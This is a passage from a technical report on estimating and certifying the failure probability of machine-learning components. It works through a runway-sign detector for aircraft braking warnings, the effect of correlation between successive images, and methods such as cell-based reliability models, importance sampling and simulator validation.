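Here Pr(*x*) is the probability of meeting the input *x* in use, and *y*(*x*) is the correct answer. The term in bold is 1 if the model errs on *x* and 0 otherwise. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls this quantity the probability of misclassification per random input.

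Suppose a network detects every No Entry sign by day and misses every one at night. Its failure probability is 0.02 at an airport where 2% of the signs come into view at night, and 0.3 at an airport where 30% do. This probability depends on both the model and the operational profile, so it cannot go on a data sheet the way a relay's failure rate can.

The definition also matches a quantity that machine-learning engineers already use. The generalization error of a model is its expected loss on new inputs, where the loss measures how bad each answer is. Under zero-one loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Because each input has one correct answer, summing over the possible answers leaves only the probability of the input:

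$$E[\text{loss}] = \sum_{x,y} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\,\Pr(x,y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y(x)]\,\Pr(x) = P_{\text{fail}}$$

Pai states this as a theorem for models that choose between two answers. An ordinary error rate can therefore estimate a leaf probability if the test images follow the operational profile. Scores that weight errors differently or average over several thresholds cannot be interpreted this way.

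The profile is hard to specify because nobody knows everything a program responds to. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A neural network's dependencies can be stranger. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, shows an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included helicopters with a similarly shaped part supporting the rotors. A test set without traffic cones would not have revealed this error.

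Daniels and Tudor also describe a program with a 16-bit counter that can work 65,535 times in a row and fail the next time, and one that mishandles 29 February but can run for 35,040 hours between leap days without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the date is one of the second program's inputs, and that leaving leap days out of the sample is a textbook mistake. The counter problem does not apply to a feedforward neural network, which keeps no memory from one image to the next, so in that respect such a network fits the statistical definition better than most conventional software does.

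The objection still holds in part, because trials may not be independent. The standard model for repeated trials, the Bernoulli process, gives every trial the same failure probability, whatever happened in earlier trials. Littlewood and Strigini find this plausible for a reactor protection system, where a year may pass between demands. It is less plausible for a camera on a taxiing aircraft, which takes several pictures of the same sign every second.

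### From a safety objective to a required recall

Pai works backwards from a quantitative safety objective to the accuracy that a network needs. The example is an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The system warns pilots when they are taxiing towards an area closed to them by a No Entry sign. A camera films the way ahead, and a neural network checks each image for the sign. Simple software then confirms the sign if the network has detected it in enough of twelve successive images. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.

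The top event of the fault tree is a malfunction of the warning. Pai rates it as minor, with an objective of 0.001 per flight hour, because pilots also watch for the signs and the system is an extra layer of protection. The leaves are a faulty indication in the cockpit warning system, random failures of other hardware, and a malfunction of the learned component. Any one of them causes the top event, since the system has a single channel without backups.

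A flight lasts four hours on average, so the whole objective comes to 0.004 per flight. The learned component gets a tenth of that, a budget of 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, which halves the budget to 0.0002. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it in effect a limit per sign.

The number of images depends on the time available to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 meters per second, and the network must be able to detect a sign from 85 meters away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 meters per second every second, so reacting and braking take 66 meters. That leaves 19 meters for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second.

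Pai requires the network to find the sign in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The component therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability *p*, the binomial distribution gives

$$P(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124, so the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives 0.00005, a quarter of the budget. The limit on *p* would be about 0.17 if only five detections were required and about 0.08 if seven were. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss probability of 0.19, using the Poisson distribution. The binomial formula gives 0.0004 for that combination, twice the budget.

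Pai considers only one kind of error in images that contain a sign, a miss, so the miss probability is also the generalization error. This turns the safety objective into requirements that a machine-learning team can work with. The true generalization error must be at most 0.124. The miss rate in testing must be at most 0.1, so the network's recall, the share of images with a sign in which it finds the sign, must be at least 0.9.

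Pai then asks how many test images are needed to keep the measured rate close to the true one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. Pai allows an error ε of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and a probability δ of 0.001 that the error is larger:

$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.012^2} \approx 26{,}393$$

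Pai also caps the "tolerable miss ratio" at 0.187 per set of twelve images, which is the binomial mean plus one standard deviation. This permits two misses in twelve but not three. Even with independent images, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the cap for one sign in nine. As a limit on every set, the cap is therefore much stricter than the safety objective requires.

The derivation is attractive because it requires a recall of only 90%. With twelve attempts, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten becomes a component that misses one sign in 20,000. The whole improvement depends on the attempts being independent.

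### Twelve images of the same sign

During the 1.2 seconds, the aircraft moves 19 meters towards a single sign, and the light stays the same. If dirt covers half the sign or the sun is low behind it, all twelve images will show the same problem. Gottschalk and colleagues used a ten-meter spacing for road images, and by that spacing the twelve images count as about two.

The problem is older than neural networks. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, noted that successive runs of a control program are often not independent, and that assuming they are can distort the results significantly. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, explain that the runs are correlated because the physical quantities the program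 reads change gradually, so its inputs follow a path and can stay in a region where it fails. The controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors, as the braking system can tolerate six misses, so the danger comes from errors that persist.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and that the independence condition does not hold, but defends the requirements on two grounds. First, they meet the safety objective by construction. Pai argues that random failure lies between the ideal of a network that is always right and the worst case of one that is consistently wrong, so requirements based on it describe the tolerable worst case. Second, the binomial model serves only to specify the requirements, which testers must verify with realistic, correlated images.

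The first defense fails because recall measures only an average, which can be acceptable even when a network consistently misses some signs. A network that recognizes nine out of ten signs in every image of them, but never recognizes the tenth, has a recall of 0.9. It meets the requirement for individual images, but the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

The second defense is partly right, because Pai's list also includes the original limit of 0.0002 for the whole component. Testing complete sequences of images against that limit would show within a few dozen signs that the imaginary network fails. The recall requirement then adds little to the safety argument. It is a design target, and it may mislead the team if they build a network with 90% recall and discover only in the final test that this was far too low.

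How far too low depends on the correlation. A simple way to model it is to give each sign its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1. The twelve images of one sign are then independent of each other once its miss probability is fixed, but a difficult sign is difficult in all of them. The number of misses follows the beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ misses}) = \binom{12}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\; b+12-k)}{B(a,b)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

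*B* is the beta function and ρ is the correlation between misses in any two images of the same sign. For a correlation of 0.1, the distribution is Beta(0.9, 8.1). Adding up the probabilities of seven to twelve misses gives 0.0081:

| Correlation | Chance of a miss in one image after a miss in another | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
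| 0.01 | 11% | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.0022 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.044 | 220 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 500 |

The component stays within its budget only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.011. At that limit, after the network misses a sign in one image, the chance that it misses the same sign a tenth of a second later rises from 10% to 11%.

That seems very unlikely, although no measurement for runway signs confirms it. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 or more between the errors of two different networks on the same image, and one network's errors on two nearly identical images should be at least as strongly correlated. *TRIM* (2026) adds evidence from video with a monitor that uses a detector's internal activations to predict whether the detector will miss an object on the road. The monitor predicted failures one time step ahead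 just as well as current ones, and did only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead, which is longer than the braking system's detection window. No monitor could predict failures that occurred independently and with constant probability on each image. The experiment covered only one detector and one dataset, and its labels do not identify which object the detector missed. Still, a guess of 0.1 for the correlation looks more optimistic than pessimistic.

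*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with PointPillars as the detector. The tracking software loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and braking must then stop for another five images to cause a crash. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses in the 55 images of an approach. In tests, the detector missed the vehicle in 5.2% of ordinary images and 4.5% of images of crowded scenes. A margin for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11%. If misses in different images are independent, the binomial formula puts the probability of 14 or more misses at no more than 0.0001 per approach. Almost nine-tenths of this comes from crowded scenes, where the margin is wide because the team had only 67 test images.

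Salay and colleagues say that the independence assumption suits typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later image too. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were of this kind, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be at least 0.001, ten times their bound. They propose a separate formula for each cause. For example, rain may disturb each measurement separately, whereas an awkward reflective surface disturbs all of them.

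### Requirements for a whole encounter

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) insists that an analyst define what counts as a trial before asking whether the trials are independent. For the braking system, the natural trial is one approach to one sign. Ladkin and Littlewood had already shown that a sequence of inputs, from one reset of the software to the next, can count as a single input. All twelve images therefore form one trial with one outcome, and correlation between them no longer matters. Separate approaches must still be independent, an assumption that is much easier to defend if they involve different airports, signs and weather.

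The component would then have to confirm at least 99.98% of signs in time. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends a NASA tool that translates restricted English into formal logic. The requirement can be written in the extended tool's grammar: "Upon sign_in_range the detector shall with probability >= 0.9998 within 1.2 seconds satisfy sign_confirmed." The probability comes after the condition because, if it applied to the whole sentence, a detector that never worked could pass on taxiways where signs are rare.

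This need not make testing much more expensive. By the rule of three, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the limit of 0.0002 with 95% confidence, and about 34,500 would support it with 99.9% confidence. Pai's 26,393 images must also be independent, so they would have to come from a very large number of separate approaches. Taking twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would reach the total, but images from the same approach are not independent and so would not provide the required evidence.

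Engineers can also change the design, but some obvious changes, such as using a faster camera, achieve little. In the beta model with a correlation of 0.1, if the rule still requires the network to find the sign in half the images, the component would miss 0.3% of signs even with unlimited images, because the network misses those signs in more than half of their images. This miss rate is about fifteen times the budget.

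Improving the network helps more. With a correlation of 0.1 and the six-detection rule, the miss rate per image, *p*, would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.009, which means raising recall from 90% to about 99.1%. Without any assumption about dependence, *p* would have to fall to about 0.00012. This is because the average number of misses per sign is 12*p* and a failure takes at least seven, so the failure probability can be as high as 12*p*/7.

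Confirming a sign after two detections instead of six would also lower the beta model's failure probability to 0.00005, back within the budget. But it would cause more false alarms, which Pai leaves for future work while admitting that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic. If the network wrongly sees a sign in 1% of images, independently, the six-detection rule produces a false alarm in fewer than one in a billion sets of twelve images. The two-detection rule produces one in 0.6% of sets. Pilots who hear too many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

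How well the lower threshold works also depends on the shape of the beta distribution. If the network never recognizes 1.1% of signs and misses the others in 9% of images, the average miss rate and the correlation are both still 0.1, but the component misses at least 1.1% of signs under any threshold. If the network instead has a miss rate of 20% for almost half of the signs and 1% for the rest, the mean and the correlation are again the same, but the six-detection rule fails for only 0.18% of signs. To choose a threshold, engineers therefore need to know how the misses are spread across signs as well as the measured correlation.

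Slower taxiing would give the network more varied views. At 15 knots instead of 30, reacting and braking take 28 meters, which leaves 57 meters and more than seven seconds for detection. The extra time helps when glare or a passing vehicle briefly hides the sign, but not when the network cannot recognize the sign from any distance. For such signs, the system needs a source of information that fails for different reasons, such as the aircraft's position on an airport map. A second network trained by another team is a weaker remedy. Daniels and Tudor recall a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected.

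Another option is a monitor that recognizes difficult conditions and alerts the pilot, but *TRIM* shows that this approach still needs much improvement. To catch 95% of the detector's failures, the paper's best monitor would also have raised an alarm on 76% of the images where the detector did not fail.

Persistent misses should have their own leaf in the fault tree. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots that must avoid unsafe areas. It sets aside a separate share of the allowed risk for situations where the vision model cannot make safe detections. For the rest, it uses a cautious detection probability, because an area that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later. If the braking system's budget of 0.0002 were split equally between this leaf and the rest, the network could persistently miss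 no more than one sign in 10,000, weighted by how often aircraft meet each sign. More images of the same few signs, even thousands of them, would provide almost no evidence about this leaf's probability.

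## Measuring how often a machine-learning component fails

The failure probability of a learned component is an average over the conditions it meets in use. To estimate it, engineers need to know how often the component errs in each condition and how often each condition occurs. Tests usually supply the error rates, and records of use supply the frequencies.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed an early reliability model that estimates both for a neural network. It divides all possible inputs into small cells. If cell *i* receives a share *Opᵢ* of the inputs in use, and the network errs on a fraction *λᵢ* of the inputs in that cell, the overall failure probability is

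$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

The method has four steps:

1. Find the shortest distance between two data points with different correct labels. Make the cells slightly smaller than that, so that each should have a single correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use with kernel density estimation, which replaces every recorded input with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. Cells without data also get a share this way.
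3. Feed the network random inputs from each cell and count the errors.
4. Combine the estimates and their uncertainties.

Zhao and colleagues treat all the estimates as independent, so the means and variances combine as

$$E[\lambda] = \sum_i E[\lambda_i]\,E[Op_i], \qquad V[\lambda] = \sum_i \left( E[\lambda_i]^2\, V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]^2\, V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[Op_i] \right)$$

The 97.5% upper bound is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

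Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square that could stand for red and green traffic lights. The square is divided into 62,500 cells. They also tried two invented datasets of the same kind, one sparse and one dense, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

| Dataset | Error on test set | Plain average over cells | Estimated failure probability | 97.5% upper bound |
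|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 | none |

In the Siemens example, weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raises the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049, because most errors occur near the border between the two classes, where inputs are also most common.

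The upper bounds for the three sets of points look too tight. They are less than half a percent above the estimates, yet the error on the test set is 3.7, 9.7 and 1.5 times the estimate. If the data are a fair sample of use, as the method assumes, the test error measures the same probability and should roughly match the estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low error rates in the cells to the robustness of the networks, but the treatment of empty cells is a likelier reason. An empty cell has no data to show the correct label, so the method takes a majority vote of the network's own answers, and a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. The gap between the test error and the estimate is largest for the sparse data, which leave the most cells empty, and smallest for the dense data.

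The independence assumption also makes the bounds too narrow. In the Siemens example, the bumps have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so one unusual data point changes the estimated shares of thousands of cells together.

Images have too many cells to test them all, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions per dimension, ten dimensions already give about 10²⁴ cells, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and tested only the cells with the largest shares of use. They tested 170,000 cells for the digits, which took about 20 hours of computing, and 23,000 for the photographs, which took about 43 hours.

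The estimate for the photographs is almost three times the test error. The method tests each image with random changes to its pixels and assumes that all such changes are equally likely in use. Real cameras mostly produce other variations, such as changes in light, so this estimate may be too high. The estimates for the points are probably too low.

In the longer version of this work, Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of regions, weighted by use. This gives an upper bound for images too, but only if errors in the estimates of each region's share of use and error rate are treated as negligible. One case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, with a fault tree that has misclassification as a leaf and loss of a safe distance as the top event. Another is a wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs. Training it on deliberately altered images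 made it more robust but lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a trade-off can reduce overall reliability.

Some later work replaces the tiny cells with fewer, recognizable conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same sum to types of driving scenario, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to groups of language-model tasks. A few dozen conditions require far less computation, but a category such as "pedestrian at night" mixes easy and hard inputs, so its error rate is meaningful only if testers sample those inputs in the proportions that occur in use.

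### Counting failures in BMW's sensors

Werling and colleagues use designed experiments to find out which conditions matter. In an invented example, specialists list four factors that might affect how far away a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane: the vehicle's offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. Each factor has a low and a high setting.

Changing one factor at a time, with 20 repeats, takes 100 runs and identifies offset and speed. Testing all 16 combinations six times takes only 96 runs. It also identifies the angle and an interaction between angle and speed, and its confidence intervals are a third narrower. Because Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, the reason is easy to see:

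$$y = 3 + x_1 - 2x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_2x_3 + \text{noise}$$

Here *x₁* is the offset, *x₂* the angle and *x₃* the speed, and each is −1 or +1. At low speed the two terms containing the angle cancel. At high speed, changing the angle from low to high reduces the result by 8, which is eight times the standard deviation of the noise. Testers who vary the angle only at low speed will never see this effect, however often they repeat the test.

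The engineers then take the joint distribution of the important factors from customers' cars and re-enact the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with conditions drawn from that distribution. The runs are therefore a sample from the operational profile of that scenario. The estimates are the posterior means under a uniform prior:

$$\text{per encounter: } \frac{f+1}{n+2} \qquad\qquad \text{per hour: } \frac{f+1}{T}$$

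where *f* is the number of failures, *n* the number of encounters and *T* the number of hours. The first formula gave the miss probabilities in the three-sensor vote. The hourly formula suits functions that run continuously. A lane-keeping function with no failures in 2,000 hours gets 0.0005 per hour.

If several sensors share a cause of failure, Werling and colleagues advise splitting the data by that cause and applying the formulas to each part. Splitting has the same drawback as giving every leaf its own noninformative prior. A thousand failure-free runs give a mean failure probability of 0.001, but dividing them equally among ten conditions gives a mean of 0.0098 for each condition.

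A sensor can also detect the vehicle too late. To model this, Werling and colleagues fit a formula that predicts the detection distance from the influence factors. In their example, the formula explains 48% of the variance in distance. The simulation adds the rest as random noise, then calculates whether the car stops in time. The probability of late detection therefore comes from a fitted model, and engineers must check the fit separately.

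Werling and colleagues also warn about over-fitting, which occurs when a network or its developers adapt to particular data. They recommend validating with separate data that developers can barely access. A network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 encounters without a miss. If the team keeps retraining and testing, and the new versions are no better, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about 90%, assuming independent results. The formula would then give a passing version a failure probability of 0.001 without accounting for the versions that failed.

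Counting failures can require a model. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. In their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor misses two dangers and raises two false alarms. One wrong label could raise the number of missed dangers from two to three, but the statistical model treats the labels as correct.

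### Histograms of the time between violations

In his 2024 presentation *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems*, Noah Carlson of the safety company Edge Case Research says that a single failure probability suits hardware but not machine learning. His method gives each leaf of the fault tree a histogram of the times between violations of a safety metric, such as a limit on position error. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from these histograms and combines them using the gate formulas to produce a histogram for the top event.

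The histogram keeps information that an average loses. A component that averages one violation per 100 hours might fail at random times or in bursts on foggy mornings, and bursts would appear as many short gaps between violations. But sampling each leaf's histogram separately loses the fact that two sensors failed on the *same* foggy morning.

A histogram of the gaps between failures also differs from a posterior distribution for the failure rate, because the spread of the gaps is aleatory. If a component fails at a constant rate of exactly one per 100 hours, 90% of the gaps will be between 5 and 300 hours long. Epistemic uncertainty about the rate depends on how many gaps the engineers have observed, but ten gaps can produce a histogram of the same shape as ten thousand. A leaf without any violations has no gaps to plot, so it still needs a prior or an interval.

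The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a violation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, build fault trees whose nodes are patterns of errors over time, such as the total time that a detector loses an obstacle during an approach. A histogram of these patterns would count only the dangerous gaps in detection, without the many harmless ones that a histogram of single missed images would include.

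Carlson compares simulated with real driving by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their histograms. If *P* gives the share of road data in each bar and *Q* the share of simulated data, the divergence is

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The measure is zero if the histograms are identical and grows as they become more different. Engineers can use it to decide which discrepancies to investigate first, but Carlson admits there is no clear way to tell which values are safe.

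This follows from the formula. Suppose 2% of the gaps on the road are dangerously short, compared with 1% in simulation. In a histogram with only two bars, the divergence is 0.0039. It is the same if half of the road gaps exceed some harmless length, compared with 54.4% in simulation, although the second simulator's error is trivial and the first understates a danger by half. If the simulator never produces a gap as short as one seen on the road, the divergence is infinite.

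Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer (2025), in *The Sotif Meta-Algorithm*, updated the approach after using it in commercial deployments of autonomous vehicles. The abstract mentions statistical tests of whether simulation and reality differ, but reports no results. Such tests would not fully solve the problem, because they can miss large differences when there is little road data and they detect differences too small to matter when there is enough data.

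### Searching for rare failures in simulation

If a component fails once in 10,000 encounters, 10,000 ordinary simulations produce one failure on average. Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. If condition *x* has probability *P(x)* in use and *Q(x)* in the tests, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_j]\,\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}$$

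A failure in a condition that the testers chose a hundred times too often therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure.

Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first use a statistical model to predict where the border between safe and unsafe conditions lies, improving the prediction with each new result. They then draw a fraction α of the test conditions from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal use, and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. DNV's account of the work, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, reports tighter bounds than ordinary sampling gave for a cruise control system and a drone. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, repeatedly shifting the test distribution towards inputs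 that have caused failures.

The danger is that the search misses a failure region. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can produce huge weights or make the estimate collapse. Suppose a component has two failure regions, each with a probability of 0.0001 in use, and the search finds only one. If all tests target that region, the estimate settles at 0.0001, half the true value, and more tests make it look more certain.

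Drawing some conditions from normal use removes this bias on average. With 10,000 tests and α = 0.9, about 1,000 tests represent normal use. They have a 10% chance of hitting the missed region, and one such failure would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to 0.0011. The estimate is therefore usually half the true value and occasionally more than five times that value. Unless the engineers have independent grounds to trust the search, the 1,000 normal-use tests can bound the missed region only at about 0.003, and adding targeted tests does not tighten that bound. A smaller α protects better against missed regions but finds fewer failures in the known one.

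### Checking the simulator against the road

The weights correct for the choice of test conditions, but not for errors in the simulator. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if its failure rate is within a margin ε of the real one with a required confidence. Their example sets ε at 0.02 and the confidence at 95%, and counts near misses as failures:

| Data | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is at most 0.02 |
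|---|---|---|---|
| 500 road runs | 17 | 0.0340 | |
| 2,000 simulated runs | 45 | 0.0225 | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated runs | 102 | 0.0255 | 91% |
| 2,000 runs on an improved simulator | 58 | 0.0290 | just over 95% |

Running more simulations reduces the random error, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator. In 50,000 runs, the accepted simulator produces 1,415 near misses, a rate of 0.0283 with a 95% interval of 0.0269 to 0.0298. Zhao and colleagues widen this interval by 0.02 at each end to allow for the simulator's bias, which gives 0.007 to 0.050 with 90% confidence.

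The 500 road runs alone give a 90% interval of 0.021 to 0.047. Adding the simulation therefore makes the estimate less precise, because the allowance for bias widens the interval more than the extra runs narrow it. A smaller margin would help but needs more road data. For the runway-sign detector, which has a limit of 0.0002 missed signs per approach, a useful margin might be 0.0001. Even with a perfect simulator, passing at 95% confidence would take about 77,000 real approaches, whereas 15,000 approaches without a miss would support the limit directly.

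Simulation is still useful for finding weaknesses and comparing designs. It can also support a leaf probability if engineers validate the parts of the simulator separately, as Werling and colleagues do with their sensor models. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) calculates how certain an approval decision can be after a finite number of simulated landings. It uses a simplified aircraft model and leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work, so its posterior describes performance only in the simulator.

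### When the operational profile is uncertain

Even if the error rate for each kind of task is known exactly, the average will be wrong if the frequencies of those tasks are wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) stresses that an operational profile must include how often each scenario occurs, not only a list of possible scenarios. It cites an evaluation in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), where GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The failure probability is about 13% if nine tasks in ten resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, and about 41% if the proportions are reversed.

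*More Agents, More Reliable?* represents this uncertainty by applying the imprecise Dirichlet model to how often each condition occurs instead of to failures. The *s* unseen trials are then *s* unseen uses, which could all occur under any one condition.

Suppose the runway-sign detector misses 0.0001 of signs by day, 0.001 at night and 0.1 in fog. Suppose also that an airline's log of 1,000 approaches contains 980 by day, 20 at night and none in fog. The observed shares give a failure probability of 0.00012, which is within the limit of 0.0002. With *s* = 2, the worst case adds two approaches in fog. The failure probability then ranges from 0.00012 to 0.00032, so it could exceed the limit.

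The uniform prior for the three shares gives a mean of 0.00022, just over the limit, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.00017, just under it. The interval shows that the log is too short to determine whether the limit is met. About 2,400 approaches with the same proportions and no fog would bring the upper bound down to 0.0002. The log would only have to record the conditions on these approaches, so nobody would have to check the detector's answers.

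### Changes after release

If the frequencies of known conditions change, the analyst can update the weights without new tests. For example, if a new timetable raises the share of night approaches from 2% to 30%, the detector's failure probability rises from 0.00012 to 0.00037, almost twice the limit. The analyst cannot do this calculation if the test report contains only an overall error rate.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can hide such a change because it assumes the failure probability stays constant. Suppose a detector misses no signs in 100,000 approaches, then misses 10 in the next 10,000 after conditions change. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean from all the data is about 0.0001, although the current rate is 0.001. The analyst can give old data less weight or model a sudden change, but both require assumptions about how fast conditions change.

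Interval methods can bound the effect of a shift in operating conditions without a model of the shift. If a fraction ε of future use falls in untested conditions, and the old failure probability *p* still applies to the rest, the new failure probability is between (1 − ε)*p* and (1 − ε)*p* + ε. With the original *p* of 0.00012, the detector is certain to stay within its limit only if no more than about one approach in 12,000 happens in untested conditions. The bound is safe but rarely useful, because few operators could guarantee so little change.

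Monitoring the inputs gives an earlier warning than waiting for failures. At a failure probability of 0.00037, a miss occurs about once in 2,700 approaches, but a rise in night approaches from 2% to 30% becomes obvious after a few dozen approaches. Edge Case Research suggests comparing the planned and actual distributions of scenarios after deployment. BMW's framework includes a team that examines every emergency stop maneuver across the fleet and sets criteria for shutting the system down where incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues note that automated cars may themselves change how often dangerous scenarios occur.

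Retraining makes old failure counts out of date, but the recorded inputs are still useful. BMW stores the sensor data from its track experiments and runs it through each new version of the software, so it does not have to repeat the experiments.

This works only while the recordings remain a fair sample. Suppose a network fails in 2 of 1,000 recorded encounters, which gives an estimate of 0.003. The team trains the next version on those two recordings, removes them from the test, and finds no failures in the other 998, so the formula now gives 0.001. But the old version also passed those 998, so the estimate fell only because the team removed the two hard cases. The team needs fresh encounters to find out whether the new version is better.

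Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of fixing a fault. If a single fault causes failures with probability *q*, and engineers fix it as soon as it appears in any of *t* random tests, the expected failure probability afterwards is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. For *q* = 0.001 and 1,000 tests, this is 0.00037. The formula assumes that the fix removes the fault completely and introduces no new ones. This assumption is questionable for conventional software and even more so for a neural network, because retraining can change its output for any input. An analyst can express doubt about a new version by discounting the old data or widening an interval, but the size of the discount is a judgment until the new version has its own test results.

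### Failures that have no leaf

One of the open problems Edge Case Research lists for its method is triggering conditions that nobody has thought of. Gansch and Adee (2023) call this kind of ignorance ontological uncertainty in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*.

Gansch and Adee suggest adding an explicit "unknown" state to a Bayesian network. In their example, 60% of the objects in front of a car's camera are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown objects. The camera overlooks 4.5% of cars and pedestrians but 70% of unknown objects. If it reports nothing although an object is present, the probability that the object is unknown is about 63%. The example shows designers that the camera may report nothing because an object is unfamiliar. But the 63% depends on the assumed 10% share of unknown objects, for which Gansch and Adee have no data. With a 1% share, the probability would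 be about 14%.

Engineers can use logged encounters to bound how often unknown conditions occur. If they classify 10,000 random encounters and every one fits a known category, the imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2 puts the probability that the next one belongs to a new category between 0 and 0.0002. This bound depends on the engineers recognizing unfamiliar conditions, and a network may react to details that people ignore, as the aircraft detector did with the traffic cone.

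It is more reliable to test the whole component in representative use and count every failure, whatever the cause. If the runway-sign detector completed 15,000 approaches without a miss, the result would support its limit and bound the combined probability of failure from all causes, including those nobody has identified. The analyst can use this result for a single leaf that covers the whole component. Dividing the leaf into known causes and testing each separately may need less data, but it leaves out the unknown causes. The analyst can add a leaf for "everything else" to include them, but can bound that leaf only by testing the whole component in real use.

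## What these probabilities can support in certification

A measured failure probability can support a component's approval only after someone has set the maximum acceptable probability and the confidence required in the estimate. In aviation, the severity of a failure's effects determines both that maximum and the development assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a design.

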